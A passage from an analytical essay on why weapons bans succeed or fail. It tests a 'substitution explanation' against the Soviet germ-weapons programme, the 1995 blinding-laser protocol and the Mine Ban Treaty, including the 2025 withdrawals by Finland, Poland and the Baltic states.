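Some Soviet officials did make the argument that the substitution explanation predicts. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that by the late 1960s many senior defence officials thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, said the military command had considered shutting it down.

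Two men did most to save the Soviet biological weapons programme. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of germ warfare, believed strongly in the weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for molecular biology. Soviet genetics was decades behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the science of heredity. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but almost all former weapons scientists described him as the programme's most influential backer.

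Ovchinnikov could argue that genetic engineering would produce deadlier germs, or germs that resisted antibiotics. If so, the marginal value of germ weapons would rise just as states were agreeing to ban them. The Soviet Union responded by building more. The United States had better science, but there is no sign that it went back to making germ weapons. This is some evidence that its renunciation had become more than a judgement about the germs available in 1969. It is not strong evidence of a taboo, because American officials had little reason to think that better germs would do anything their nuclear weapons could not.

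Soviet planners may have thought otherwise. The scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed suggested several military uses:

- After a nuclear exchange, smallpox or plague could kill Americans who had survived it, and other diseases could destroy crops and livestock.
- In a war with restricted use of nuclear weapons, germs could disable the defenders of a port or airfield and leave it intact for advancing Soviet troops.
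- In a war with China, they could help to offset China's much larger population.

The interviewees did not have the clearance to see war plans, so these were educated guesses. The equipment was also poorly suited to attacking American survivors. Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems, sprayers and bomblets dropped from aircraft, could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles. Europe and China were within range. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and using nuclear weapons there would have carried serious political risks. Use against ports, airfields or Chinese armies is therefore more plausible, but nobody outside the Russian government can check this while the records remain secret.

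The lack of inspections made cheating much easier. A state that expects to keep its weapons secret can sign a ban, get credit for signing and still avoid most of the stigma. In the inequality, secrecy lowers s without requiring the state to give up v. Inspectors at Biopreparat's plants would at least have made cheating riskier. Leitenberg says that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from the British draft, though according to Kissinger's paper, the 1969 version provided only for UN investigations of suspected violations.

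Inspections might also have eased Soviet suspicions of the United States. In 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited the former American germ-warfare laboratories, which the US government was converting to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial. In mandatory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued.

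Until mid-1971, American intelligence encouraged this belief by using a double agent to send Moscow false reports that the United States was still secretly making germ weapons after 1969. The 2012 history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggests that such reports may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the reports did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He found no mention of them in the Central Committee papers available to him, which date from 1986 to 1992, and Soviet intelligence never found an American programme.

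Suspicion of the United States only partly explains the Soviet programme, which continued for two decades without any sign of an American rival. Officials with access to raw intelligence probably knew that the Americans had stopped. Soviet policy was also partly responsible for the lack of inspections, since a government planning to cheat was unlikely to accept them. In 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators then obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996.

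The military uses and the lack of inspections probably both mattered. But the best-supported explanation is that a general and an ambitious scientist wanted the Soviet programme, genetic engineering gave them a new argument for it, and secrecy protected it from people who might have asked what it added to nuclear weapons. Brezhnev left most military decisions to the defence ministry, and even there few people knew about it.

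### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The Soviet programme shows that a great power with a substitute can still break a ban, so a substitute is not sufficient for a ban to succeed. But it may be necessary, as the strict version of the substitution explanation claims, because the Soviet case does not show that a ban can succeed without one.

| | The ban succeeds | The ban fails |
|---|---|---|
| The great power has a substitute | Fits the strict version | Also fits: the substitute was not sufficient |
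| The great power has no substitute and needs the weapon | Refutes the strict version | Fits the strict version |

On the usual reading, the United States belongs in the top left of this table and the Soviet Union in the top right. Neither case can refute the strict version. The Soviet case is some evidence against the weaker version, because the two superpowers had much the same substitute and only the United States complied. Anyone who uses biological weapons as the model of an easy ban has to account for both cases.

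Soviet cheating should not count as a confirmation of the strict version without papers showing what Soviet planners thought germs were for. If they saw a task that only germs could perform, the Soviet Union would move to the bottom right, and its cheating would confirm the strict version. But an analyst could make either outcome fit by describing the task as mass killing when a state obeys and as capturing intact airfields when it cheats. The American papers of 1969 guard against this in the American case because they record what officials thought germs were for.

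### Rhodesia and Russia

Rhodesia's white minority regime, a much weaker government, used germs as weapons in the late 1970s, when it was short of troops and money and losing a war against black nationalist guerrillas. Glenn Cross, who reconstructed the secret programme in *Dirty War* (2017), found that its agents mostly poisoned supplies they expected to reach the guerrillas, for example by putting pesticide on clothing and thallium in food. They also put cholera bacteria in water supplies, with little apparent military result.

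Rhodesia's government was desperate and had few alternatives, and it was willing to use disease, as one would expect from the military argument. But it found ordinary poisons more useful, which suggests that germs were a poor weapon even for a state without good substitutes. Rhodesia was not a great power, and few of its victims could have retaliated in kind, so the case provides little evidence about what restrains the large military powers.

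Doubts about Russia have continued. In 2012 Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop, and in 2014 Leitenberg reported that three military laboratories remained closed to foreign inspectors. He thought it impossible to tell whether offensive work continued there. But in its April 2024 arms control compliance report, the US State Department assessed that Russia maintains an offensive germ-weapons programme in violation of the convention. Russia denies this, and the convention still has no inspectors who could settle the question.

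## Blinding lasers

A portable laser needs little power to destroy a soldier's sight, because the lens of the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina. This concentrates the beam about 100,000 times, according to a US Army legal opinion reprinted in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). Binoculars and gunsights concentrate it further. By 1995 eight countries, including all three great powers, had reportedly researched laser weapons that could blind. None is thought to have fielded them in large numbers before states banned them that October.

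A few soldiers had probably suffered laser injuries by then. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, relays a Red Cross account of an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker through his range-finder and lost his sight at once. But unlike gas and mines, blinding lasers had no record of mass casualties, so campaigners had to persuade governments to worry about future victims.

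### The campaign, 1986 to 1995

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was unlawful. Doswald-Beck (1996), who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states interested in the weapons objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference only asked governments to take care when they developed new weapons.

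In the 1988 opinion, American military lawyers defended the lasers by arguing that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering only if its wounds are worse than those of comparable weapons. Bullets and shell fragments also blind soldiers, and often kill them, so the lawyers thought a laser was more humane. They also saw a contradiction in a ban. An army could lawfully blind a soldier riding on a tank while measuring the distance to the tank with a laser, but could not aim a laser at another soldier walking ten metres away. The legal argument has some force, but it weakens the military case for the laser, because an army that can already disable a soldier with a bullet has less need of a new way to do it.

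The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, partly to answer the claim that it is better to be blinded than killed. Participants disagreed about whether the law already forbade deliberate blinding, but most wanted a treaty. Many government officials remained sceptical. They accepted that civilians needed protection, but not that the law should limit the harm done to enemy soldiers in battle.

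Sweden's opportunity came in 1993, when France requested a conference to review the CCW, mainly to strengthen its rules on mines. Swedish diplomats pressed for permission to raise other weapons there. In September 1994 the Red Cross published a pamphlet called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a photograph of gassed soldiers on the cover. This was a clear case of grafting, since it used the stigma of gas against a weapon that few people had seen. Groups representing doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed it outright.

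### American and Chinese lasers

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995), a campaign group, published details of ten American laser programmes. The army described them as weapons against optical equipment, but the group argued that all ten could also blind people. The best-documented American systems, and the Chinese one that alarmed governments that year, were these:

| System | Purpose and capability | What happened to it |
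|---|---|---|
| Laser Countermeasure System (US Army) | Rifle-mounted; found and disabled sights and binoculars; could burn a retina at 3,000 feet | The Army ordered the first batch in August 1995, and the Pentagon cancelled it in October |
| Dazer (US special operations) | Hand-held predecessor; only two existed; went to the Gulf War but saw no use | The command withdrew it by September 1995 |
| Stingray (US Army) | Similar weapon for armoured vehicles; went to the Gulf War but saw no use | It had no funding for further production in 1997 |
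| Saber 203 (US Air Force) | Visible laser that warned or dazzled people; Marines took it to Somalia in 1995 | Developers were reportedly adapting it as a dazzler in 1998 |
| ZM-87 (Norinco, China) | Tripod-mounted; advertised as injuring eyes at 2 to 3 km and dazzling them at 10 km | Norinco had apparently stopped selling it by 1996 |

Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited its laser at arms fairs in Manila and Abu Dhabi in March 1995. The company stated in its sales leaflet that a major use was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Doswald-Beck thinks the Chinese and American weapons helped the campaign, because ministries could no longer dismiss such weapons as a distant possibility.

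American officers were already uneasy about such weapons. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the American force in Somalia, forbade his troops to dazzle or temporarily blind people with lasers. The Marines could still shine a red beam on someone's chest, which frightened people away because it suggested they might be shot.

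### The Pentagon reverses its position

In January 1995 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, told other delegations that the difficulties a protocol would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". Members of Congress had begun writing to the administration to ask for a change of policy, and 51 of them signed a letter to the defence secretary, William Perry, on 31 July.

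On 1 September, Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, and announced support for a treaty. The day before, the Army had signed a contract for the first Laser Countermeasure Systems. In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had worded the ban to protect every existing programme. The Army evidently read it that way too. According to the Roanoke Times' *Laser Gun Blinds, Is Forbidden* (1995), an Army spokesman said the weapon could blind someone looking through a gunsight, but production would go ahead because its purpose was to disable the sight.

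On 5 October John White, Perry's deputy, ordered the Army to stop. General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, complied but replied that the programme was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war, according to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995). Negotiators in Vienna finished the protocol's text the same day, and the conference adopted it on 13 October.

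### What the protocol permits

The Red Cross wanted a rule that began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have outlawed the act whatever device a soldier used. The protocol instead outlaws a type of device, in words taken largely from Perry's policy. France understood the protocol's phrase "specifically designed" to mean designed exclusively to blind, which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by adding a second function. The Red Cross persuaded delegates to cover lasers that have blinding "as one of their combat functions".

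Other proposals failed or were weakened. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections. The January draft had forbidden anyone to use laser beams against eyesight. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder would face war-crimes charges. Germany replied that the real concern should be the victims of blinding. The final text puts the duty to take precautions on governments and does not directly forbid soldiers to blind people with other lasers.

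The ban's largest gap is its exemption for lasers used against optical equipment. A laser aimed at a camera may destroy its sensor, but one aimed at binoculars passes through them and burns the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate, so the exemption for "incidental" effects cannot cover it. Arkin reads the text more literally and concludes that it protects only the naked eye.

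The protocol is the clearest case of a ban drafted around substitutes because it leaves so many other lasers lawful, though only some of the permitted lasers are substitutes. Dazzlers are, and so are lasers that disable a soldier's gunsight. Range-finders do a different job, and exempting them kept the ban from taking away something armies valued highly. In the inequality p × d + s > v, v would have been very large for a ban on every laser that might blind, but it was small for a ban on lasers designed to blind the naked eye. Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, also says that the narrow scope allowed many major military powers to accept the ban.

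But careful drafting alone cannot explain why the United States changed its position. The January draft already exempted incidental blinding by legitimate lasers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Laser Warfare's Blinding Effect*, an opinion article from August 1995, criticized the United States for still resisting even though the proposal let armies attack optical and electronic sensors. Later changes gave the United States more protection, but it negotiated them after dropping its opposition.

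The protocol's wording also cannot explain why the Pentagon cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System. Army lawyers had concluded in 1994 that the weapon would remain lawful even under a ban, because its main purpose was to disrupt optics, and the final protocol arguably permits it. Civilian leaders stopped it anyway, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* later quoted a source who blamed the "public stigma of laser weapons". The wording probably made the treaty acceptable to the armed forces, while the campaign against blinding lasers brought the United States to the negotiations and ended a programme that the wording might have allowed to continue.

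### Why the United States defended the lasers until 1995

If the lasers were so easy to replace, the United States could have accepted a ban in 1986. One possible reason it did not is that the armed forces valued them highly until the last moment, and some evidence supports this. The Marine Corps listed the 29 items it most wanted for close combat, and a laser for use against enemy sights and other lasers ranked fourteenth. Charli Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that blinding lasers had "considerable military utility".

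Most of the evidence suggests that blinding lasers had limited military value. Human Rights Watch noted that nobody at the Red Cross meetings had argued that the lasers were militarily essential, although participants described several uses for them. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on them, yet in July 1995 the Army was still planning the tactics for using its new laser. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, and a soldier who fired it could not easily tell whether it had hit anything. Long-range precision weapons could destroy the same targets. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, so it had a reason to call the weapons useless, but the technical problems and the lack of settled tactics are harder to dismiss.

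Most official statements that the weapons had little value came after the decision. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. That was true only in a narrow sense, because the Marines had a formal requirement for a laser that attacked optics and could blind the person using them. Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon said the cancelled weapon had little real value and was too heavy, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, which also said the Pentagon was "bowing to protests" from human rights groups. The weapon weighed 42 pounds, but the Army had known that when it ordered production.

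A government may defend a weapon of little value simply because it risks almost nothing by doing so. Before 1995 few Americans had heard of blinding lasers, so the US government risked little by defending them. Several services ran separate programmes, and the Pentagon had no overall policy on blinding until it reviewed the matter in the summer of 1995. Officials also worried that a ban would restrict range-finders and target designators, which American forces used constantly, so much of the American resistance was meant to protect these other lasers.

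Fear of enemy lasers gave the armed forces their own reason to want a ban. The Marines warned that enemy lasers could deny them "the ability to look directly toward the enemy". Experts at the Red Cross meetings predicted that advanced countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. The Red Cross later said that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The United States relied heavily on optics and trained observers, so it had a lot to lose if every army could buy blinding lasers. In the U.S. Senate's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), the State Department supported joining the protocol mainly because it would reduce the risk that blinding lasers would spread and because it confirmed that other battlefield lasers were lawful.

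But fear of enemy lasers does not fully explain the timing either. The Marines had first responded to the threat by asking for a laser of their own. In June 1995, after Norinco had exhibited its weapon, the Army still decided to buy the Laser Countermeasure System. The administration changed course only after the Human Rights Watch report in May and the congressional letter in July, as a conference approached at which it would have been almost alone. Doswald-Beck credits the report, the press coverage and further Red Cross lobbying with prompting the Pentagon's review.

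Campaign pressure therefore best explains why the United States dropped its opposition to a ban in 1995, and the weapon's low value best explains why it could do so easily. This fits the strict version of the substitution explanation, because the United States gave up little it needed. The case also counts against the idea that a substitute is enough, since the United States had other ways to disable enemy soldiers throughout the nine years it opposed a ban.

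Much less is known about why Russia and China agreed. Russia supported a ban at a preparatory meeting in August 1994. Two years later an American intelligence report, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998), concluded that Russia "leads the world in the development of laser blinding weapons". China took no clear position until the conference opened, then criticised one German proposal as too weak. None of this shows what either country's generals thought of the weapon.

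### Compliance since 1995

The ban on deliberate blinding has apparently held. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written 20 years after the protocol, says that no state has produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, including states outside the treaty. Compliance has been strong, but the ban's effect is harder to judge because armies might have lost interest in such a limited weapon anyway. The best evidence of an effect is that in 1995 the US Army planned to buy about 2,500 of its rifle-mounted lasers and Norinco was looking for customers. Some armies would probably have fielded these weapons without the campaign and the treaty.

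Dazzlers have caused more trouble. In 1998 Human Rights Watch reported that American developers seemed to be modifying former blinding-laser projects, including the Laser Countermeasure System, for use as dazzlers. Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006), summarising a newspaper report, said that the treaty had not stopped the American armed forces from developing lasers that could blind. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser strong enough to blind someone temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The permitted substitute can therefore become the forbidden weapon at closer range, and outsiders may have to guess which effect the designer intended.

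Governments have repeatedly accused one another of aiming lasers at aircrews. In 2018 the Pentagon said lasers from near China's base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen, which China denied. Germany accused a Chinese warship of targeting one of its surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea in July 2025, and that November Britain said a Russian ship had directed lasers at Royal Air Force pilots. None of these governments reported permanent blindness, so the incidents probably did not break the protocol. But they suggest that states see considerable use in attacking eyesight as long as the damage is temporary.

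Several countries have built high-energy lasers to burn through drones and missiles, and the reflected light can injure the eyes of people far from the target. The protocol allows incidental blinding but obliges members to take precautions against it. A commander who fired such a laser at a cockpit to blind the pilot would violate the purpose of the ban, but might argue that the weapon was designed to destroy aircraft.

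## Anti-personnel mines

In 1998 the United States promised to join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if it could replace its anti-personnel mines. Finland stayed outside until 2012 so that it could plan and budget for replacements first. Governments rarely say plainly in advance that a decision depends on finding a substitute, so the mine ban is a more direct test of the substitution explanation than the bans on gas, biological weapons or blinding lasers. The results are mixed. The United States found some replacements but still has not joined, and Finland joined but left in January 2026.

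### The campaign for a ban

A basic anti-personnel mine costs a few dollars and works for years without a crew. It slows infantry, and its explosion alerts the defenders. It also stops enemy soldiers from walking up to anti-tank mines and removing them.

In 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the British demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They first hoped for a ban through the CCW, whose members reviewed its rules on mines in 1995 and 1996. The CCW works by consensus, so any government that relied on mines could block a ban. Its members agreed only that detectors must be able to find every anti-personnel mine, and that mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy or deactivate themselves. The United States, China and Russia accepted these rules, which let them keep using mines.

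Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, got around the deadlock in October 1996 by inviting any willing government to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban. Price stresses that activists, besides grafting mines onto older taboos, shifted the burden of proof to governments, which had to explain why they needed mines. Negotiators adopted the treaty in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the campaign and its sister coalition against cluster munitions.

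Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were of little military use as well as cruel. In 1996 the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts and found no evidence that mines had decided any of them. That April, fifteen retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be "militarily responsible" as well as humane. Officers seldom argue for giving up a weapon, so their letter is better evidence than the campaigners' claims. But the signatories were retired, and the serving officers responsible for defending South Korea still wanted mines. In July 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the regional commanders wrote to Congress to oppose a ban.

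### The exceptions the United States wanted

American delegates to the final negotiations in Oslo wanted to keep using mines in Korea, to exempt the anti-personnel mines in "mixed systems", to postpone the main obligations for nine years and to be able to withdraw during a war. The other governments rejected these demands, and on 17 September 1997 Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

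The Korean exception was made because Seoul lies within about 50 kilometres of the border and North Korea had an army of roughly a million. American planners wanted mines to delay the first assault until reinforcements arrived.

A mixed system scatters anti-tank mines on the surface, where infantry could easily pick them up, along with anti-personnel mines to protect them. Many European armies instead used anti-handling devices, which set off an anti-tank mine when someone moves it. The treaty permits these devices but bans the anti-personnel mines in American mixed systems. Its drafters exempted what suited the governments that were ready to sign, whereas the laser protocol had exempted the weapons that the United States wanted to keep.

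The treaty also offered the United States little protection in return, because North Korea was not going to join whatever Washington did. In the inequality p × d + s > v, p was therefore close to zero for the most important enemy, and stigma (s) alone would have had to outweigh the value of the mines (v).

### The search for alternatives

Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives that would let it stop using anti-personnel mines by 2003 outside Korea and by 2006 in Korea. The following year his administration promised to sign the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon had fielded suitable alternatives to both its anti-personnel mines and its mixed systems.

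The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed possible replacements in *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001). It thought that some could be ready by 2006, but did not expect them to do everything that existing mines did. It was more hopeful about later years, when new technology might produce systems that outperformed mines and complied with the treaty.

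In one candidate to replace the long-lived mines in Korea, sensors would report an intruder and a soldier would decide whether to set off the charge. The Army also wanted a switch, the "battlefield override", that would let the charges explode by themselves when someone touched them, presumably for attacks too large or too fast for one operator to handle. The switch would have made the system a mine under the treaty, but the system was lawful without it. The Army eventually fielded a version without the override, called Spider.

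By then the promise to join had lapsed. In February 2004 George W. Bush's administration said that after 2010 the United States would stop using persistent mines, which stay live until someone clears them or steps on them. It would keep self-destructing mines and would not join the treaty. So the United States gave up the mines it could replace, partly with other mines, and kept the rest, much as the substitution explanation predicts.

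The remaining mines may not have been as hard to replace as the Pentagon said. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2002, the armed services could give Congress's auditors no evidence that these mines had killed or injured any enemy soldiers or changed how the enemy moved. Some commanders had avoided mines for fear of harming their own troops and slowing their own advance. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since that war.

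This points to a second way the substitution explanation can become impossible to refute. An analyst may define a weapon's job too broadly, but a government that wants to keep the weapon can define the job so specifically that no substitute qualifies, even if the weapon has seldom done that job in war.

### American policy since 2014

| Date | President | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
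| 2014 | Obama | No production, and no use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| January 2020 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere |
| June 2022 | Biden | No production or export, and no use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| November and December 2024 | Biden | Two transfers of mines to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump | Self-destructing mines allowed anywhere |

The reasons for the changes were mostly military. In 2020 the White House said that Obama's restrictions could put American troops "at a severe disadvantage" in a war. The Department of Defense based its new policy partly on a study it completed in 2018. FCNL's *Current U.S. Policy on Landmines* (2021), a brief from a Quaker lobbying group, notes that the change also moved authority to use mines from the Pentagon's civilian leaders to regional commanders.

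In 2022 Biden went back to the Korean exception and said the United States aimed to join the treaty eventually. He then sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. According to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*, the administration agreed to a second batch twelve days after the first, despite criticism at home and abroad. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, explained that Ukraine needed something to slow Russian attacks, which now began with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles. The change in enemy tactics made mines more useful, and a government that had recently accepted most of the ban made an exception to its own policy.

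Pete Hegseth cancelled the Pentagon's rules implementing Biden's policy on 2 December 2025, after Trump had revoked the policy itself. In his memo for the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, he argues that mines channel attackers into places where American firepower can destroy them, and that this takes fewer troops and less ammunition. He ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days and told them to expect that it would have no geographic limits. He also gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs 45 days to identify gaps in the armed forces' ability to block ground, so he lifted the limits before that study was done.

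Democratic presidents restricted US use of anti-personnel mines in 2014 and 2022, and a Republican lifted the restrictions in 2020 and 2025. The armed forces' alternatives to mines changed much more slowly, so the availability of substitutes does not explain these reversals. The presidents probably differed in how much political and moral harm they associated with mines, and in how much military risk they would accept to avoid it. This is good evidence that stigma can affect a great power's policy, but such restraint may be worth little if it depends on who is president.

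Each change left some limits in place. Hegseth's interim rules still forbid persistent mines and require every mine to self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. The Pentagon may also look for alternatives that put civilians at less risk. The armed forces give up little under these limits, because self-destructing mines serve their purposes.

### Finland

Finland has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia and defends it mainly with reservists. It stayed out of the treaty in 1997 because its army regarded mines as a cheap and necessary part of that defence. Nearly every other member of the European Union joined, so Finland's diplomats had to defend the weapon to partners that had renounced it.

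In 2004 the Finnish government decided to delay joining the Mine Ban Treaty until 2012. It planned to spend some €300 million on replacements for its mines, much of it after joining. Finland is stronger evidence for the role of substitutes than many other cases, because the government budgeted for the replacements years before it gave up the mines. Finland joined on schedule and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015.

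Both explanations account for part of Finland's decision to join. If Finland had cared only about military value, it could have kept its mines and saved the money. It had a reason to join because it wanted to stand with other European governments, and the replacements let it do so at a military risk it would accept. Russia never joined, so, as in Korea, the treaty did not restrain the enemy Finland feared.

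The replacements seem to have satisfied Finland's armed forces for a while. In June 2022, four months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Finnish Defence Forces said that anti-personnel mines were "not seen as a critical and necessary capability", according to ICBL-CMC. They had adapted their operations to the treaty. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries issued a joint statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty.

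Opinion then shifted quickly. By late November 2024 a group of lawmakers and former officials was urging Finland to leave the Ottawa Convention, and the chief of defence, Janne Jaakkola, wanted to reopen the question because of how Russia was using infantry in Ukraine. The government finished a review in March 2025. On 1 April the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced that Finland would prepare to withdraw, although it was "not currently facing an immediate military threat". He said leaving would give Finland more ways to prepare for a changing security environment.

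The government did not publish the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found a specific task that the replacements had failed to perform. The armed forces' statements in 2022 suggest that any such task was not obvious.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Four other countries on NATO's eastern border left at about the same time. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in their weapons. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice, unless the country is at war.

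| Country | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stockpile |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stockpile |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Produce mines |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Produce mines |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Produce mines |

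These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines (Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026)).

Two of the armies concerned had recently advised against leaving the treaty. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces assessed it and concluded that the country should stay in. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines", with the same or greater effect. He thought mines added little to other obstacles and worked poorly against mechanised infantry and heavily armed units. He added that soldiers would have to watch the minefields day and night, even in peacetime. In December 2024, three months before the ministers' statement, the Estonian commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee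 that Estonia could defend itself successfully and that there was "currently no need for us to withdraw".

Generals who expect a war usually ask for more weapons, so these statements deserve considerable weight. Still, an officer in a treaty state has some reason to say that his army can manage under the treaty, and Merilo spoke only of the present. The substitutes Kalniņš preferred also need ammunition, and the war in Ukraine showed how quickly an army can run short of shells, so an adequate substitute can become scarce within months.

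The public evidence suggests that governments became less willing to rely on substitutes alone because the perceived threat grew, not because the substitutes failed. They came to expect a longer war against more infantry, which raised v in the inequality without any change in their own arsenals. The strict version of the substitution explanation can accommodate this, since the value of a substitute depends on how well it would perform in the war that a state expects to fight. But it would not have predicted that Estonia and Latvia would leave the treaty so soon after their own commanders had said that they could manage without mines.

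The ministers may also have wanted to signal resolve, since they presented withdrawal as a sign that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. A government can want a weapon for that reason even if its army has little use for it.

The norm against mines was too weak to keep the five countries in the treaty. All five had voted for the annual UN resolution supporting it, and all had condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross, the African Group and at least 22 members of the treaty expressed concern about the withdrawals, but ICBL-CMC describe the public reaction of other members as "relatively muted". Acting together probably made leaving easier, because no single government had to take all the criticism. A norm may therefore weaken the same way it spreads, with each departure making the next one easier.

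Devereaux argues that American allies can renounce cluster munitions and still count on the American arsenal. The same argument applies to mines. In November 2025 every NATO member except the United States still belonged to the treaty, and several had let the United States store anti-personnel mines on their territory after they joined the treaty. These members gave up less than it appeared, and their membership is weak evidence of what they would have done on their own.

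The argument fits the withdrawals less well. Finland joined the treaty in 2012, when it had no alliance with the United States, and left after it joined NATO. Biden's policy barred the United States from laying mines in Europe, though a president could have changed that in a crisis. In March 2025 many European governments also doubted that the United States would defend them. That may have made them want mines of their own, but the ministers did not give it as a reason.

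### Ukraine

Ukraine had joined the treaty but never finished destroying its mines, which it was required to do by June 2010. A country at war cannot withdraw, so on 18 July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended. Its lawmakers argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally. Ukraine had joined relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States pledged not to use force against it.

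ICBL-CMC reply that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", and that its drafters had exactly this kind of war in mind. At a Geneva meeting that Ukraine did not attend, the other members also declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. They have the better legal case, but they had no way to make Ukraine comply.

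Evidence that Ukraine uses anti-personnel mines has grown, although nobody outside the armed forces knows on what scale. One volunteer group raised money online for parts to make 10,000 mines with 3D printers. Drones would drop the mines near Russian positions, and the group said openly that they would not self-destruct. Yet in April 2025 the government reported to the treaty's other members, in capital letters, that Ukraine did not produce anti-personnel mines. As with gas, stigma seems to have prompted a denial without stopping the weapon's use.

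Ukraine had few good alternatives to anti-personnel mines. It was short of infantry and artillery shells, and it faced repeated attacks by soldiers on foot. The substitution explanation predicts that a state in this position will return to a banned weapon.

### How countries outside the treaty behaved

Bower's *Norms without the Great Powers* (2015) argues that a treaty can change what states outside it feel obliged to do and to justify. The record on mines gives this considerable support. The annual UN resolution backing the treaty won 142 votes in 1997 and 173 in 2024. No country voted against it until 2023, although the United States has abstained throughout. China has stayed outside the treaty but usually votes in favour. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea say they support the treaty's humanitarian aims but cannot join because of their security needs, and none of them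 defends the mine as an ordinary weapon.

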